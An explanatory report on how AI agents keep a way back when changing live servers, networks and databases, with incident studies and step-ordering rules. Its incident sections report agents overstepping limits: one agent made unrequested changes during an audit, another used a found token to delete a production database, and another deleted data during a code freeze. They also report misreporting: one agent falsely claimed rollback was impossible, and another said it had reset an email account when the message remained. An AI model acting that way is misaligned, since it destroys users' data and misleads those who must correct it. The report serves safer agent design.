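# How AI agents can keep a way back when they change live systems

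## What is a recovery path, and how can a change cut it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool and reads the result. Some agents administer computers. They restart services, edit configuration files, resize servers and change who may log in. They often do this on a live system, meaning one that people or other programs depend on while the agent changes it, such as an online shop's database or an office network during working hours.

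The agents mostly use the tools that human administrators use. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for infrastructure work, gave each agent a command shell, root privileges (unrestricted rights on a Unix machine) and SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote machine. Cloud providers sell agents that work through the programming interface (API) that customers use to create and alter rented machines. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Execute Mitigations*, the company's Azure SRE Agent can run almost any Azure command-line command that its permissions allow, including commands that resize a machine or give an account a new role. It refuses deletions and any command that touches Azure's store of keys and passwords. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers an Ops Agent that proposes an operation, a target and the steps for reversing it, then waits for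 a person to approve.

### Commands that travel over the thing they change

Each of these agents needs a control channel, the connection and permissions through which an operator or agent issues commands to a system. For an agent on SSH, the channel includes the server's network address, its firewall, the SSH service, the agent's login key and every router in between. Administrators routinely change all of these. Control is in-band when the commands travel over the system they change, and out-of-band when they take a separate route.

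Network engineers knew about this problem long before language models. In *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity*, Eckert and Behringer (2018) describe it as a circular dependency, in which maintenance needs the same connectivity that it alters. Engineers who set up a new network have to work outward from the operations centre, because they cannot reach a device until the devices between it and the centre work. When they change an existing network, they have to know that each step will not cut off something further out. Eckert and Behringer identify changes to routing, security and addressing as needing particular care.

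From the late 1990s, network operators built physically separate networks just for management, so that a change to the production network would not affect the management network. Eckert and Behringer judge the cost of buying and running a second network too high for many smaller providers and most enterprises. A single server can have a cheaper version. *How to Regain Access After a UFW/Firewalld SSH Lockout*, a tutorial from the hosting firm EPY Host, describes a small independent computer on the motherboard with its own processor, network port and address. This computer gives an administrator a remote screen and keyboard even when the server's operating system refuses every connection. Gao and colleagues gave their agents this kind of access for hardware tasks. An agent without credentials for it has only the in-band route.

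### The four parts of a recovery path

A recovery path is everything an operator needs to finish a change or return the system to an acceptable earlier state. It has four parts: a working control channel, the saved state, the authority to restore it, and a restore procedure that works. Losing any one of them is enough to leave the operator unable to complete or reverse the change. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give a similar list in *Can You Undo It?*, which proposes classifying agents' actions by how far someone can reverse them. They argue that having an undo command does not by itself justify letting an agent act alone, because the undo also needs the prior state, the authority to write it back and a path that somebody has verified. The control channel is listed separately here because an operator can't use that authority on a remote system if their commands don't reach it.

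A firewall filters the network traffic a machine accepts, so it can block the channel an agent uses to log in. A common Linux firewall, ufw, refuses incoming traffic by default once enabled. If an agent logs in over SSH to make a server safer and enables ufw without first adding a rule for SSH, it blocks its own next login. The remedy in Debian's manual page for the program, *ufw* (2023), is to add the SSH rule before enabling the firewall. EPY Host points out that the command "ufw allow ssh" opens port 22, so it doesn't help on a server whose SSH service listens on port 2222.

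The agent may also miss the mistake. The manual warns that enabling ufw can drop existing connections, but firewalls often keep accepting traffic from connections they have already admitted. In that case, the open session works normally while every new login fails. EPY Host therefore advises administrators to keep the first session open and test the rules by starting a second. An agent whose tool opens a new connection for each command has no earlier session to use if new logins fail.

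A change can delete backups along with the data they protect. On the hosting platform Railway, wiping a volume (the virtual disk that holds a database) deletes all its backups, as Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns, and restoring an old backup removes every newer one. With Amazon's managed databases, whoever deletes a database chooses whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. If they decline both, the data can be recovered only from a manual snapshot or a copy in another region, if either exists, or possibly by Amazon's support staff within six days.

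An operator can lose the authority to make changes even when the data and the connection are intact. Chittimalla (2025), in *How to restore my lost IAM access*, asked for help on a Microsoft forum after accidentally removing their own roles from a cloud subscription that nobody else could administer. Chittimalla still owned the billing account, but could no longer assign a role or even open a support request from the portal. The answer Chittimalla accepted was that an account with the organisation-wide Global Administrator role can grant itself access to the subscription. Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts describes how an organisation can lose access at that level too. This happens when every administrator must activate their role before using it, activation needs approval, and nobody has named an approver. Only an active administrator can then approve the activation, and no administrator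 is active. Microsoft recommends keeping at least two emergency accounts whose roles are permanently active.

The restore procedure tends to be the last part of a recovery path to fail, and its failure is the easiest to miss. A script may contain an old password, or expect a directory that someone has since renamed, and nobody finds out until they need it. Railway's guide starts from the rule that "a backup you have never restored is unverified". It recommends a drill in which you restore the backup into a scratch database, compare the row counts with production, and record how long the restore took and how old the backup was. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, the code-hosting company, deleted data from the wrong database server. GitLab nominally had several backup procedures, but its staff could neither find nor use the backups they expected.

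Returning a system to a recorded earlier state is a rollback. Some effects lie outside any state that an operator could have recorded. If a shop restores last night's database after a customer's payment has gone through, it deletes its record of the payment but does not return the money. The operator can instead compensate, which means taking a further action, such as issuing a refund, to offset an effect that nobody can reverse exactly. According to Waghmare and Sufi, restoration brings back the prior state, while compensation may leave a limited difference that the operator accepts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, uses "rollback" more broadly, applying it to corrected memories, half-finished workflows and committed payments. The distinction is useful because a good backup provides most of what a rollback needs but helps very little with a refund. Some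 effects can be neither rolled back nor compensated for, such as a person having read an email, an example Vanlightly gives in *Remediation*.

### Moving a server from address A to address B

The order of steps alone can cut a recovery path, even in a small job. For example, an agent has to move administrators' logins on a remote server from management address A to a new address, B. The agent is connected over SSH to A and has no out-of-band route. Each firewall rule allows logins to one destination address, a kind of rule that ufw supports, and the firewall refuses all other logins. The surrounding network already carries traffic to both addresses, and removing one address from the server leaves the other in place. Customers reach the server at a third address, which the job does not change.

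The job has four steps: add address B to the server, allow B in the firewall, remove A's firewall rule, and remove address A. The table lists these steps in two different orders and shows where a new login would succeed after each step.

| Step | An order that works | New logins succeed at | An order that locks the agent out | New logins succeed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add address B | A | Add address B | A |
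| 2 | Allow B in the firewall | A and B | Remove A's firewall rule | neither |
| 3 | Remove A's firewall rule | B | Remove address A | neither |
| 4 | Remove address A | B | Allow B in the firewall | the agent cannot send this step |

In the order that works, the agent logs in at B after step 2 and does the rest from there, so it never removes the old way in before it has used the new one. The other order removes the old settings too early. After step 2, the agent may still be able to recover, because the session it opened earlier can survive the loss of the rule, and the agent could use that session to send "allow B" at once. Step 3 removes the address that the session depends on. The server now has address B but no rule that lets anyone in. Only "allow B" is missing, and the agent knows that command and has the authority to run it. Both old settings would also be easy to restore. But the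 agent has no channel for sending commands, so for this agent the state is what planning researchers call a dead end.

A technician with a keyboard plugged into the same server can fix it in ten seconds. Whether a step can be undone therefore depends on who is trying. Waghmare and Sufi's classes rate an action relative to a particular actor, given the authority and recovery tools that actor already has.

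### Harmful, permitted, undoable

Whether a step does harm, whether the agent may take it, and whether anyone can undo it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. If the agent removes A's firewall rule too early, no customer notices and root privileges permit the step, but the agent may have no way to put the rule back. If an agent overwrites a shop's price list with zeros and restores the correct file an hour later, the file is fully recovered, but the shop has given away stock during that hour. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility as an addition to checks on severity and authorisation, not a replacement for them.

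Microsoft explains that permissions determine which resources its Azure agent can reach, while a separate run mode determines whether the agent asks a person before changing them. In autonomous mode, it acts first and reports afterwards. Neither setting indicates whether a change would leave a recovery path. The same product's ban on deletions is more relevant to recovery, but it still misses many harmful changes. For example, a new firewall rule can block every administrator without deleting anything.

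### Why a language-model agent is exposed

Human administrators also lock themselves out, which EPY Host calls a "rite of passage", but a person at a terminal usually sees the cursor freeze and stops typing. An agent can put several commands into a single tool call and read the output only when the call returns. By then, the commands after the one that cut the connection have also run. In *My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*, server owner rentierdigital describes an AI tool that was supposed only to audit the machine but made seven changes in thirty seconds. It broke the SSH service's configuration, wiped the administrator's login keys, then restarted the service.

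Reading the output helps only if the agent reads it correctly. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder, assumed it had succeeded, and then destroyed a user's files by moving them one at a time into the missing folder. An agent that loses its connection has even less evidence, because it receives no output at all. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do to infrastructure, treats this as a separate hazard and notes that after a timeout an agent cannot tell whether a cloud operation took effect. An agent that removes address A over a session to A will see a timeout whether the command worked or the network briefly failed. If it assumes the network failed, it will keep trying an address that no longer exists.

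Some agents also run on the machine they are changing. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, describes a coding agent that deleted the home directory of a developer's Mac, including the store of saved passwords. The deleted files included the agent's own login, so it could no longer reach the service it ran on. A rule against incoming SSH cannot cut off an agent that is already running on the machine, but the language model usually runs in a provider's data centre. A rule against outgoing traffic, a wrong name-server setting or an ordinary reboot can therefore stop the agent between two steps, leaving the server half-changed.

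## What has happened when people, automation and AI agents lost the way back?

The outages that cut off customers of Facebook in 2021 and of the Canadian telecoms company Rogers in 2022 also cut off the channel each company used to control its own systems. No AI agent was involved in either outage. The sequence of events is clearer than in most AI agent accidents because Facebook published its own account and consultants examined the Rogers outage for the regulator.

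### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private backbone of fibre-optic cable. During routine maintenance on 4 October, someone ran a command meant to assess available backbone capacity. According to Facebook (2021), the command instead took down every connection in the backbone. A tool that audits such commands should have stopped it but had a bug.

An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries, the lookups that turn a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. A site that cannot reach a data centre stops advertising its DNS servers to the internet, because the safeguard is designed to treat this as a fault in the site's own connection. With the backbone down, no site could reach a data centre, so they all stopped advertising their DNS servers. The servers were still running, but the rest of the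 internet could not find them.

Facebook's engineers had now lost their normal route into the data centres, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used to find the fault. Facebook also had out-of-band access, but that was down too, and the company did not explain why in its account. It sent engineers to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down, as did routers designed to be hard to modify even with physical access.

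Once the backbone was working again, the engineers brought the load back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have crashed services again or put the electrical systems at risk. The engineers had practised gradual recovery in drills that took a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

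### Rogers, July 2022

The Rogers outage began at 4:58 a.m. on 8 July 2022 and lasted about 26 hours. More than 12 million customers lost service, and emergency calls and electronic payments failed. Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of upgrading its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. While tidying up the configuration of some routers, staff deleted a filter that limited the routing information those routers sent to the core. The core routers had no overload limit of their own and crashed within minutes, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

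Rogers reached its equipment through a management network that ran over the core, a circular dependency that network engineers had warned about for years. When the core failed, remote staff could not reach the management network, and the operations centre had no link from another carrier, so Rogers had to send people to the router sites. Its staff also used Rogers phones and internet, so they struggled to talk to each other until the company sent out SIM cards from other operators.

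Rogers could not identify the cause for about 14 hours. At first, staff did not have the error logs from the crashed routers. They had also made several changes in the same maintenance window, so it was hard to decide which one to roll back. Saving a configuration for each change is of limited use if the operator doesn't know which change caused the damage.

Rogers first rated the whole upgrade as high risk. Its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the sixth phase to "Low" because the earlier phases had gone well, and the lower rating exempted the change from laboratory testing and higher levels of approval. But the earlier successes were poor evidence of what deleting this filter would do. An agent that grows more confident with each step that works could make the same mistake.

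Rogers has since built a separate management network. In a July 2026 letter listed on the CRTC's *General Information* page about the outage, the company told the regulator that it had implemented every measure Xona recommended.

### Agents that cut their own channel

There are few public accounts of AI agents locking themselves out. The most detailed is by rentierdigital, the server owner whose AI tool turned an audit into seven changes. After reading the tool's findings, the owner approved disabling a remote-display setting and stopping a program that was using too much memory. None of the seven changes was part of either fix, except restarting SSH, which the first fix may have required. One change put a login time limit in a part of the SSH configuration file that does not allow that setting. When the tool restarted SSH, the service failed to start.

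The server kept running, and the owner could still open n8n, an automation program on the same machine, through its web page. The owner used it to read the configuration file and find the faulty lines. But n8n ran without root privileges, so the owner could not use it to fix the lines or restart SSH.

An out-of-band route, the hosting company's remote console, finally worked. The owner had never tested it, and it garbled everything typed on a French keyboard. The AI tool eventually wrote a program that sent characters directly to the console, and used it to run a repair script already on the server's disk. The lockout lasted about two hours, and the owner blames the untested console for one of them. All of this comes from a single undated account by a pseudonymous developer, which doesn't explain how the program got past the console's login prompt.

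The second case has better evidence, because researchers set it up and published the logs. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and chat channels. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break the agents. One researcher gave an agent called Ash a secret, a made-up password, and later asked it to delete the email that contained the password.

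Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it offered to reset its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher, who was not Ash's owner, approved, and approved again when Ash double-checked. Ash then deleted its local email setup and reported that it had reset the account. It had removed its own access to the mailbox, but the message containing the secret was still on the email provider's server, where the owner saw it.

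The agents had needed a lot of human help to set up email, and Ash's owner had to reinstall it by hand. Ash had lost only one of several channels and could still use chat, but it probably couldn't have deleted that message without its owner's help. The coding agent that deleted a Mac's home directory similarly deleted its own login.

### PocketOS: the database and its backups

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their bookings. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It found that a credential did not match. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It found an access token in an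 unrelated file and, with one API call, deleted the volume, which held the production database.

The backups disappeared with the volume, as Railway had warned in its documentation. The newest backup that Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

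Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the same command but differs from Crane's account of the token. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens and that this one had the broadest scope available, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS was storing a token that could delete its database, and Crane did not know it.

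They also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that the agent had deleted them. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab also says the customer would have had 48 hours to cancel a deletion made through the dashboard. The API call took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

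Railway had restored the data by Sunday. In 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch, while SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* gives about an hour. Crane had been waiting for more than 30 hours when the first post went up, so most of the delay came from reaching someone with the authority to restore the data. It is unclear when the two men first made contact, because Crane's post quotes a reply from Cooper and then complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

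PocketOS had lost every recent copy that it could restore on its own. It recovered using a copy that belonged to Railway, and Crane had not known whether that copy existed.

### Other deletions, and where the surviving copies were

Something similar had happened in February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how a coding agent was migrating the community's infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. The file was out of date, and when the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command against it, the command wiped the production database and AWS's automatic snapshots. AWS's support staff turned out to have another snapshot, and DataTalks.Club had its data back the next day. Here, too, the customer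 could not have restored the data without the provider.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recovered his files without help after Claude deleted them. On 4 November 2026, he asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that he returned from lunch to find the autumn syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes gone. Dropbox, a file-storage service, had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach, and Baude restored the files from those. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* also reports the recovery through Dropbox. Nobody has disclosed which Claude model or interface he used, so it is unclear whether Claude misread the request or a file tool went wrong. These documents were not a live system, but the case shows how a saved copy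 can survive an agent's mistake.

Cross also describes an unverified report from September 2026 that a coding agent deleted about 48,000 of a project's original files in 103 seconds, after a developer told it to change only a test copy. The reported cause was a Windows directory junction, a folder that points to another folder, which made the originals look like part of the copy. The agent also deleted the project's local Git history, which a developer would normally use to restore earlier versions of the files. This history was on the same disk as the files, where the agent could reach it.

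### Replit: the agent denied that a rollback was possible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent on Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted the production database even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. It then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin repeated this claim and then corrected it: "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

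The saved state was there, Lemkin had the authority to restore it, and the procedure worked. Only the agent's claim that recovery was impossible was false. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among those a rollback reverses. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. A false claim like this can cause further damage, because a user who believes it may abandon a good backup or overwrite it while rebuilding.

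Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Losing the channel and losing the data

The table sorts the main cases by which part of the recovery path failed.

| Case | Part of the recovery path lost | What brought the system or data back |
|---|---|---|
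| Facebook | Control channel, both in-band and out-of-band | Engineers sent to the data centres |
| Rogers | Control channel | Staff sent to the router sites |
| rentierdigital's server | Control channel | The hosting company's console |
| Ash's email | The agent's channel to its mailbox | The owner reinstalled the email setup |
| PocketOS | Every recent backup the customer could restore | The provider's off-site copy |
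| DataTalks.Club | The database's automated snapshots | A snapshot held by AWS support |
| Baude's notes | None | Dropbox's version history |
| Replit | None, although the agent reported otherwise | The platform's own rollback |

In the first four cases, somebody had to find another way in. An extra backup would not have let Facebook's engineers into their routers, for example. In the last four, the access channel worked throughout and carried the command that deleted the data, so a second channel would not have helped PocketOS.

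News coverage of agent accidents is mostly about deleted data, and research that counts reported incidents does not correct for this. For example, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of its sample of 547 incidents involving coding agents, and "system degradation" in 75.1%. A lockout would presumably count as system degradation, along with many other failures, so the figures don't show how often agents lose access. Lockouts may also go unreported because they make a dull story, since the owner gets back in through a console and nothing is missing.

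### Disputed causes and missing denominators

The companies involved often have a reason to prefer one explanation. In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage that the Financial Times later linked to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create" the environment, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. AWS has never published its internal report.

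Amazon called the interruption "brief" and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that a second incident reported by the newspaper had not happened. Gizmodo quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

The two explanations are compatible. A role with too many permissions would explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, and Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro did so. Amazon also made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards. Kiro is missing from the table because Amazon does not describe in its reply how engineers restored the service. Without that account, readers cannot tell whether any part of the recovery path failed, or which part.

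An agent's own explanation is weak evidence as well. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane published the list as a confession. But the agent wrote that answer after the event, in response to a question that assumed it was at fault. Replit's agent had sounded just as sure when it wrongly said that a rollback was impossible.

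Second-hand reports can also repeat the worst early account of an incident after better information is available. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". It is dated 27 April, the day after Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin had no way to roll back, but quoted Masad on Replit's backups a few lines later.

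Even accurate reports cannot show how often agents lose the way back, because nobody counts the jobs that went well. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent-related events, including 92 failures in which no attacker was involved, and warn readers not to calculate failure rates from them. Among the generative AI systems that took an action, real harm occurred in 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems and 8% of those for systems that need a person's approval. This difference is not strong evidence that requiring approval prevents harm, because only two of the records for approval-based systems describe an accident or an attack in the wild. The rest are vulnerabilities and demonstrations that researchers disclosed, which rarely involve real harm.

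The well-known cases in the table probably make recovery look easier than it is, since all of them ended with the system or the data restored. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial effort to recover from. In the unrecoverable cases, some users lost personal data they had never backed up, and others lost work they had not yet committed to Git.

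## In what order should the steps of a change be taken?

Ash, the agent that a researcher asked to delete one email, removed its own email setup before finishing the job. An agent can avoid this mistake by ordering its steps so that, after each one, it still has a working way to finish the change or return to an acceptable earlier state.

The rule covers every step because a change can stop between any two of them, for example when a machine reboots, a login expires or a person halts it. In its advice on large infrastructure changes, Google tells planners not to ignore unlikely but catastrophic events that "can crop up mid-flight". If the agent has followed the rule, whoever takes over the half-finished change still has a way back.

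### Four safe orders out of 24

Moving administrators' logins from address A to address B takes four steps: add address B, allow B in the firewall, remove A's firewall rule, and remove address A. These steps can be taken in 24 different orders. In theory, all 24 lead to the same final configuration, so comparing the starting configuration with the intended one does not show which orders are safe.

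A new login at A works until the agent takes either removal step, and a new login at B works only after the agent has taken both addition steps. To keep at least one address usable throughout, the agent therefore has to make both additions before either removal. The two additions can go in either order and so can the two removals, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 safe orders out of 24, or one in six. In the other 20, the first removal closes A while B is still incomplete.

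Even those four orders rely on B working once its address and rule exist. The SSH service may be set to listen only on A, or the rule may contain a typo. So after the additions and before the removals, the agent should log in through B and run a harmless command that needs root privileges. This has to be a new connection, because the old session through A doesn't test B. If the login fails, the agent can still repair B through A. Without this test, it would discover the fault only after removing A, when it could no longer repair anything.

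The agent can't count an untested path as a way back, because it is only guessing how the system behaves. The remote console in rentierdigital's lockout was an untested path.

The agent can also follow a safe order backwards. To undo the whole job after removing A's rule, it restores that rule before it touches anything belonging to B. Each state on the way back is one it has already passed through. This works only if every step has an exact inverse, which is usually true of configuration settings and rarely true of deleted data.

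### How often changes cause outages

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) studied 103 reports that Google's engineers wrote over two years about serious failures in the company's networks. In nearly 70 of these failures, a planned operation such as a software upgrade was in progress on the part of the network that failed. The operation was not always the cause. The figure is also not a failure rate for planned operations, because Google wrote reports only on kinds of failure it had not seen before. *Snowcap* (Schneider, Birkner and Vanbever, 2021) cites a figure that operators' configuration updates caused 56% of network incidents at Alibaba.

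Two of these failures, both at Google, involved the states between steps, though many of the others had nothing to do with the order of steps. In one, engineers working on a cluster's power supply planned to switch off 30% of its network switches, bring them back, and then switch off the next 30%. They expected to lose about 30% of the cluster's network capacity at each stage, but they lost more than 50% because of how the network and the power system were laid out.

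In the other failure, an automation script took links out of service and restored them in a carefully designed order. Google had recently introduced a new way of grouping links that needed a slightly different order, but the script still used the old one and cut a cluster off from both of the company's long-distance networks. An agent that follows a written procedure runs the same risk if the system has changed since the procedure was written. Govindan and colleagues recommend reassessing the risk at every step and being able to roll back if it rises.

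### Build the new path before removing the old

Site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large software services running, has several rules of thumb about order. The most general is to build the new path before removing the old one, as in the four safe orders for the server. In a blue/green deployment, which AWS (2021) describes in a customer guide, engineers run the old and new versions of an application in two identical environments and shift users' traffic from the old version to the new one. They can shift the traffic back because the old environment is still there.

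Keeping both costs money. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* notes that a blue/green deployment means paying for two full environments while it lasts. A rolling update, which replaces machines a few at a time, needs less spare capacity, but the operator has to set up the old version again to roll back. The same guidance describes a check that serves the same purpose as the test login through B. It holds back production traffic until a test passes or a person approves.

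Google applies the rule to features as well as machines. According to Govindan and colleagues, when its engineers introduce a new network feature, they leave the older one in place and can switch back to it at once with a control they call a "big red button".

### Save the state before diagnosing or repairing

Looking for a fault can destroy the evidence of it. Restarting a crashed service clears whatever it held in memory. Opening a database can change its files. SQLite, a widely used database program, may delete its log of recent changes when the last connection closes, and agents have lost data this way in a benchmark test. An agent should therefore copy the files, logs and current settings before it runs any diagnostic command that might alter them. It should keep the copy where the repair can't reach it, unlike PocketOS's backups.

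A full copy takes time, and customers are waiting during an outage. In some large failures, Google's operators first drain the affected cluster, which means sending its users' requests to other clusters. They look for the cause afterwards, when they are under less pressure. But draining is itself a change, and Govindan and colleagues report that it has sometimes overloaded the network. An agent working on a single server has nowhere else to send requests, so it has to weigh the minutes a copy takes against the chance that its first repair makes things worse.

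### Change the far end before the near end

When engineers change a network over its own links, they often have to start at the far end, even though they build networks outward from the operations centre. Suppose an operator at head office manages a branch router over a single link, which works only if the routers at both ends hold the same password. Changing the head-office router first drops the link and leaves the operator no way to send the new password to the branch. If the operator starts with the branch router, the link also drops, but the operator can still reach the head-office router and restore the link by changing its password to match.

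While the link is down, the operator can finish the change but can't see the branch router or undo anything on it. If the operator mistyped the password there, the link will stay down. Where the routers can accept two passwords at once, it is safer to add the new one at both ends and test it before deleting the old one. Where they can't, the branch router needs a timed automatic reversal, which restores the old password unless someone confirms the new one before a deadline.

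The same order matters for ordinary traffic. McClurg, Hojjat and colleagues (*Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates*, 2014) moved traffic in a simulated data centre from one core switch to another. When they changed the switch nearer the sender first, it forwarded packets to a core switch that did not yet have instructions for them, and for a while every test packet was lost. When they prepared the core switch first, the connection held.

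### Change one small part first

A canary is a small part of a system that receives a change before the rest does. For software on the switches that connect racks of servers, Google might start with 0.1% of the switches in a small cluster. It then moves to larger fractions, repeats the process in a larger cluster, and only then updates the whole network. Govindan and colleagues write that engineers watch each stage for a few days to a week.

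A canary limits the damage a fault can do but doesn't make the fault any less likely, as the engineer Brooker (2022) explains. It limits the damage only if enough time or enough requests pass between stages for trouble to show. This is a particular problem for agents, because an agent can update one server, see no error and update the other ninety-nine within a minute, gaining almost nothing from starting with one. According to AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, a typical rolling deployment also limits the size of each stage, replacing at most 33% of the machines in an environment at a time so that the rest can carry the load.

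An agent should not use the switch that carries its own connection as the canary, because a fault there would cut it off from all the others. A canary also offers little protection when changing a small part of a system can bring down the whole system. At Rogers, a change to some routers crashed the core of the network.

### Split an incompatible upgrade into two releases

Some upgrades leave behind data that the old software can't read. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says the most common reason its engineers could not roll back was a change of protocol, meaning the format or timing that programs rely on to exchange data. Its main example is a service that stores data in XML, a text format, and needs to switch to JSON, another text format. If the engineers make the switch in one release, the updated servers start writing JSON while the rest can still read only XML. Rolling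 back doesn't help, because the old version can't read the JSON already in storage.

AWS splits the change into two releases, which it calls Prepare and Activate.

| Version | Can read | Writes | Can engineers go back one version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | XML | XML | not applicable |
| Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | yes, because no JSON exists yet |
| Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | yes, because the Prepare version reads JSON |

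Either release can be undone safely on its own, but once the servers have written JSON, undoing both would bring back a version that can't read it. AWS therefore waits between the two releases, usually for a few days, until its engineers are confident that they won't need the original version again. They also check that every server has received the Prepare release, since many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy. They keep the service able to read XML until they have rewritten every old file.

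An agent should update the programs that read the data before those that write it. To undo the change, it should roll back the writers first, so that no program is still writing the new format when the readers can no longer parse it.

A change can cause this trouble even without a new file format. In another of AWS's examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and an engineer changes the interval to ten. During the upgrade, servers with the old setting receive no signal for more than five seconds, treat the updated servers as dead and close the connection. The two-release version first makes every server accept a ten-second gap between signals, then slows the signals down. An agent would find it hard to recognise this change as dangerous, because only one number is edited.

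AWS looks for such problems by rehearsing the upgrade and the rollback on test servers. Engineers install the new version on about half of the servers, then on the rest, then roll all of them back, with realistic traffic throughout. Some earlier rehearsals had missed faults because one test environment had a single server for each service and another updated all its servers at once, so the old and new versions never ran side by side. Willison (2022) quotes a paper by the team behind DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, that gives another reason for the rehearsal, which is that a rollback may not return the system to its state before the upgrade.

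### Computing a safe order

A person can find the four safe orders for the server by hand, but ten steps can be taken in more than 3.6 million orders. Researchers have written programs that search for safe orders for network changes. The operator states a property that must hold throughout, such as "the management station can reach every switch", and the program checks it in each intermediate state.

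The server example shows why this is quicker than trying every order. Each of the four steps is either done or not done, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible states, seven of which leave an address usable. The program starts from the unchanged server. It tries removing A's firewall rule, finds that no login works, and discards all six orders that begin with that step. Removing address A first fails in the same way, so two checks rule out 12 of the 24 orders. The program rules out another eight when it tries a removal after only one addition.

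Checking every state is also a stricter way to grade AI agents. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a set of network tasks for agents, counts a run as safe only if the network meets the task's constraints after each action. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the final network does what the operator asked, and leaves rollback procedures and temporary routing problems out of scope. An agent could get full marks on *NetConfArena* even if its order of steps cut customers off halfway through, as long as it could still send its remaining commands.

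McClurg and colleagues built their search for software-defined networks, in which a central program controls how each switch forwards packets. Their tool learns from each failed attempt and reports when no safe order exists. In tests on artificial networks of up to 1,500 switches, it took at most 129 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. The largest job changed 1,015 switches. The tool also works out when the operator has to pause to let packets already on their way leave the network. In the largest job, only two of about 1,400 possible pauses were necessary.

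Most networks are harder to predict than this, because their routers exchange information and choose routes for themselves. Schneider and colleagues simulated a common reorganisation of routing sessions, the connections over which routers exchange routes, on 80 real network layouts. In half of the networks, more than 85% of the random orders they tried caused lost traffic or a forwarding loop. The rule of thumb of adding all the new sessions before removing any old ones did much better, but it still caused such faults in a quarter of the networks. In more than a tenth of them, over 85% of the orders that followed this rule failed.

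Building the new part first works on the server because adding address B doesn't affect address A. But adding a routing session can break the old path, because the session offers routers new routes and a router switches at once to any route it prefers. Before relying on building first, an agent needs to know whether the new part will affect the old one.

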